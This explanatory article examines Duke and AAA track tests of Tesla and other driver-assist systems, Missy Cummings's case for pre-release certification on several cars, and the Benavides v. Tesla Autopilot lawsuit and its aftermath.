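The track test produced larger differences. Each car drove at 40 mph, with automatic steering and cruise control on, toward a six-foot inflatable dummy in a shirt and jeans that an operator pulled across the road. Model A never displayed the dummy, warned the driver or braked in 120 runs. Model B displayed it in 122 of 123 runs and braked in 103. Braking did not differ measurably between good and degraded lane markings.

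Each of the three Model B cars accelerated with the dummy in the road during one of its runs. All three events happened where the lane markings were good, but three are too few to show that the markings were the cause.

Cars B1 and B2 braked in nearly every run, but Car B3 braked in little more than half. B3 also detected the dummy later than the other two cars, by about 100 feet according to the paper's text and 80 to 90 feet according to the averages in its tables. At 40 mph, even an 80-foot difference means about 1.4 seconds less warning.

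The team timed the dummy to clear the car's path even if the car did not brake, so a run without braking was not necessarily a failure. An inflatable figure may also be harder for some systems to recognise than a person. Both points make Model A's zero hard to interpret, but they do not explain why B3 differed from two cars that faced the same dummy. Cummings and colleagues do not list the cars' software versions, so the same question remains open for B3 as for Car 2. The follow-up shows that the Duke team's earlier result was not confined to three Teslas in one fortnight.

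### Repeated trials by other testers

Driver-assist systems can give the same result run after run. For its *Evaluation of Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2022), the American Automobile Association (AAA) put one car of each of three models through four scenarios on a track, five times each. No car hit a slower vehicle or a cyclist ahead of it in its lane, and every car hit an oncoming dummy car in every run. Five of the 15 runs with a crossing cyclist ended in a collision. According to Axios' *Assisted-driving systems aren't collision-proof, AAA testing shows*, all five involved the Subaru, while the Tesla and the Hyundai stopped every time.

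Each car therefore either always hit the target in a given scenario or never did. The Duke team's cone test gave similarly consistent results, but its lane departure test did not. AAA tested only one car per model, so it could not have found a car that behaved differently from others of its model, as Car 2 did. Weather may add variation that neither team could capture, because both tested in dry conditions. AAA's *Study* (2022) summarises an earlier round of bad-weather tests in which the cars strayed over their lane markings 69% of the time.

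More recent testing has moved towards varied conditions. For AAA's *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), testers drove five vehicles in congested highway traffic for an average of 342 miles and 16.2 hours each, as Turner reported in the trade press. AAA found problems with lane centring and with the response to vehicles cutting in, and asked manufacturers to make it more obvious when a function switches off. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* describes how Europe's rating programme has built variability into its crash-avoidance tests for the first time by widening the range of conditions in each scenario. Such tests can expose a system that works only under ideal conditions, but finding a car like Car 2 or B3 requires testing several cars of the same model.

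## How did Cummings use the results in her case about driver-assist systems?

Cummings used the Duke results to argue that the United States checks driver-assist systems too late and on too few cars. Her argument has five steps:

1. Cars of the same model can behave differently.
2. A test of one car with one software version can therefore miss a fault.
3. Manufacturers can change safety functions through over-the-air updates without outside review.
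4. NHTSA acts mainly after defects have appeared on the road.
5. Certification should therefore cover several cars and several software versions before release.

The Duke tests are good evidence that cars of the same model can differ and that testing only one car can miss this. The claims about updates and NHTSA need other evidence. The case for certification also depends on its cost, which the team did not study.

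### What the tests support

Car 2 drove at the cones in every run, and the other two cars never did. This one case is enough to show that cars sold as the same model can behave differently, whatever the cause. A regulator who tested only Car 1 would have missed the problem.

The number of cars a regulator would need to test is less clear. If a share *p* of all cars has a fault that always shows up in testing, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cars all lack it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If one car in three has the fault, a regulator would miss it 67% of the time by testing one car and 30% of the time by testing three. If one car in 20 has it, a regulator testing three cars would miss it 86% of the time and would need to test 59 for a 95% chance of catching it. Testing "several cars" would therefore catch common faults but not rare ones, and the regulator would have to repeat the tests for each software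 version.

The tests provide little evidence about the effect of software versions, because Car 2 also had a different computer and drivetrain. In the abstract of their 2020 report, Bauchwitz and Cummings wrote only that over-the-air updates "may induce latent issues", and made the modest recommendation that practitioners develop a richer set of tests that capture variation within and between cars. In the 2022 IEEE paper, they made a stronger claim, criticising a regulatory process that relies on finding problems after release. They based that paper on the same runs from March 2020, so the stronger claim did not come from new data.

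### Updates and the regulator

American carmakers certify their own cars. NHTSA writes safety standards and can investigate defects and seek recalls, but it does not approve a model before it goes on sale. A manufacturer can therefore change a car's driver monitoring overnight, as long as the change breaks no federal standard, and in 2020 no federal standard covered driver monitoring.

Updates can also make cars safer. Tesla used them to carry out its 2023 Autopilot recall of about two million cars without owners having to visit a garage. Requiring a regulator to review every update first would delay repairs as well as new faults. Cummings's argument is therefore stronger for updates that change how a car steers, brakes or warns its driver than for updates in general.

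Court records from a lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash provide better evidence of late regulation than the Duke tests do. Judge Beth Bloom summarised the history in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. NHTSA, which, unlike the NTSB, can enforce such changes, later concluded that Autopilot's controls did not sufficiently ensure driver attention. Tesla began its recall in December 2023, about six years after the NTSB's recommendations. NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked, and told Tesla that it knew of 20 crashes since the recall.

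This history supports earlier review, but not necessarily testing several cars. NHTSA identified a weakness in the design that all the cars shared, so a careful test of one car could have found it. Testing several cars is necessary only to find a fault like Car 2's.

### Drivers as testers

In a 2021 talk, Cummings asked whether manufacturers were using drivers for beta testing, in which ordinary users try out unfinished software. Tesla labelled Autosteer "beta". According to the same court order, Musk had admitted that Tesla improved Autopilot with data from its customers. But many companies use such data to improve products already on sale, so this alone does not show that the software was unsafe to release.

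Cummings discussed the word "beta" again when she testified in the lawsuit in July 2025. Tesla's lawyer cited Musk's explanation that the company used the word to tell drivers the software was unfinished and to discourage complacency. According to The Star's *Tesla spars in court over Autopilot alert two seconds before crash* (2025), Cummings replied that she had seen no evidence that the word was meant to tell drivers anything, and that in her professional opinion its purpose was to avoid legal liability. She had no data of her own on how drivers understood it. Before the trial, she had acknowledged that she knew of no scientific study showing that the beta message or the name "Autopilot" confused users.

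### Bias and the cost of delay

Cummings became a safety adviser to NHTSA in 2021. Musk responded by calling her "extremely biased against Tesla", and some of the company's fans petitioned against her, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025). She told Musk on Twitter that she would be happy to sit down and talk with him. Critics also objected that she had sat on the board of Veoneer, a driver-assist technology supplier that could profit if regulators required more sensors or better driver monitoring. She has also served as an expert witness in at least two other lawsuits against Tesla over Autopilot.

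These are good reasons to check her work closely, especially where she and Bauchwitz used judgment, such as in choosing an unusual construction layout or counting every Autopilot shutoff as unsafe. The counts themselves are less of a concern because the team published enough detail for others to recalculate them. The errors in the published statistics did not change which differences were significant.

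A more serious objection to her proposal is that delaying driver-assist systems could also lead to deaths. Four business groups made a similar argument about liability in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). They wrote that large verdicts would lead manufacturers to abandon technologies that could save "countless lives". They also pointed out that extra safety features can cause harm. For example, a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may brake for hazards that do not exist and cause a crash behind it.

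Delaying a driver-assist system leads to more deaths only if the system prevents more crashes than it causes, which the Duke team could not measure in 120 runs. Musk once claimed that Autopilot would have saved about half a million people if every car had had it, but Tesla's public figures are weak evidence for this. Mendel Singer, a statistician who testified in the lawsuit, said that Tesla counted other cars' crashes from police reports, whether or not a safety system such as an airbag had deployed. Tesla left out many comparable crashes of its own cars, according to the trial excerpts in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025). Benefits also differ between functions, so evidence that automatic emergency braking saves lives would not show that automatic steering does.

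### Benavides v. Tesla

The lawsuit concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. He was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph although cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that road. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

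Cummings testified for Angulo and Benavides Leon's family. She told jurors that Autopilot was "defective" and that its driver monitoring did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, as Local 10's *Expert calls Tesla Autopilot ‘defective’ in Miami federal trial* (2025) reported. She also criticised Tesla for not using geofencing, which would block Autopilot on unsuitable roads based on the car's location. Asked why Tesla had not done so, she said she believed it was a way to sell more cars. The owner's manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads and never in construction zones, but the car let McGee switch it on along a two-lane rural road. She said the manual was hard for drivers to access.

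Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. On cross-examination, its lawyer pressed Cummings to agree that an alarm 1.65 seconds before impact had given him enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The car was then about 150 feet from the Tahoe, traveling at 62 mph. McGee braked 0.55 seconds before impact, about 1.1 seconds after the alarm. Cummings acknowledged that he might have been responding to it, but said it was impossible to be sure.

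Before the trial, Tesla asked Judge Bloom to exclude Cummings's opinions. Under the Daubert standard, which federal courts use for expert evidence, a judge decides whether an expert is qualified, uses reliable methods and can help the jury, but not whether the expert is right. On 26 June 2025, Judge Bloom admitted all four opinions that Tesla had challenged.

| Cummings's opinion | Tesla's objection | Why Judge Bloom admitted it |
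|---|---|---|
| Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads outside its intended use | No industry standard required a restriction, and only General Motors could impose one in 2019 | A product can meet industry standards and still be defective, and the NTSB had recommended restrictions |
| Force on the steering wheel is a poor way to measure attention | The car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel in the last 20 seconds | The NTSB had criticised the method, and McGee was distracted even with a hand on the wheel |
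| The car detected obstacles but neither warned nor braked | She could not say how Tesla should have designed the system | The car's video supported her account, and Florida law asks what an ordinary consumer would expect |
| Tesla did not warn or train drivers properly | She had no studies to support this | She could rely on her expertise, McGee's testimony and a Tesla survey in which 47 of 675 German drivers thought the car could drive itself |

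Judge Bloom barred Cummings from repeating some deposition remarks that the judge called inflammatory and unduly prejudicial. She also excluded two opinions of the plaintiffs' other expert, the engineer Alan Moore, on driver training and beta software, because he had not explained their basis. Cummings's comparison with Ford's BlueCruise, which she cited as a system restricted to suitable roads, was weaker than it appears in the ruling, because Ford did not release BlueCruise until 2021, two years after the crash.

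Judge Bloom's order does not mention the Duke tests, and neither do the trial excerpts that CleanTechnica published. Tesla's lawyers said that Cummings's opinion on driver monitoring centred on the long delay before an alert. The Duke team had measured that delay on the highway, but the order does not link her opinion to those measurements. The crash involved a different model from the one Duke tested, and it happened at night while the driver was pressing the accelerator. Judge Bloom excluded one set of Tesla's own crash tests partly because the cars had driven in daylight at 25 mph towards the back of a target. She would probably have rejected the Duke tests as a re-creation of the crash for similar reasons.

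In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Tesla's share of about $129 million in compensation was roughly $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $243 million. Tesla asked Judge Bloom to throw out the verdict (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025), but she upheld it on 20 February 2026. The jury had to decide only whether Tesla's design and warnings contributed to this one crash, not whether Teslas of the same model behave alike or how regulators should test them.

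Tesla has appealed. On 9 July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cut would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

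The business groups supporting Tesla argue that geofencing and camera-based driver monitoring were not standard in 2019, and that consumers would not have expected them. In a separate case in February 2025, a Florida appeals court called Autopilot's features "state-of-the-art" and refused to allow a claim for punitive damages. Judge Bloom found the case before her different because she had more evidence of what Tesla knew and could have changed.

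The case also supports Cummings's complaint that outsiders cannot easily examine these systems. According to Electrek, Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

### What has changed since 2020

Tesla has addressed part of Cummings's criticism of driver monitoring. In May 2021, it began using the cabin camera in the Model 3 and Model Y, in addition to the steering wheel sensor, to look for inattentive drivers. The change came in an over-the-air update, so a 2018 Model 3 with later software may monitor its driver quite differently from the cars the Duke team tested.

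Tesla has also since introduced week-long suspensions for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings. McGee's car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times in three months, but each lockout lasted only until the next drive. He would pull over, put the car in park and start again, on average within two and a half minutes. The Duke driver used much the same reset between runs. Cummings said before the trial that the 2023 recall would "probably" have prevented the crash because McGee would have been suspended that day. Tesla's lawyers objected that earlier suspensions would have changed when he received later ones, so nobody can know whether one would have covered the day of the crash. The recall did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for.

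In January 2026, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada, where adaptive cruise control remains standard. It still sells its more capable "full self-driving" system, which also requires a driver's supervision. By July 2026, NHTSA had expanded an investigation of how that system performs in poor visibility to 3.2 million vehicles, Electrek reported. NHTSA still investigates systems after their release, a practice Cummings complained about, but it now has more information because it has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems since June 2021. That order helps the agency find problems sooner, but it sets no standard for how well a car must monitor its driver.

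Experience with Ford's BlueCruise suggests that the features Cummings recommended are not enough on their own. BlueCruise works only on approved highways and uses a camera to watch the driver's face, yet in 2026 the NTSB found it ineffective against visual distraction. It would have met a rule that required only a camera and geofencing. To catch that weakness before release, a regulator would have to test how well the monitoring works with distracted drivers, a test the Duke team did not run either.
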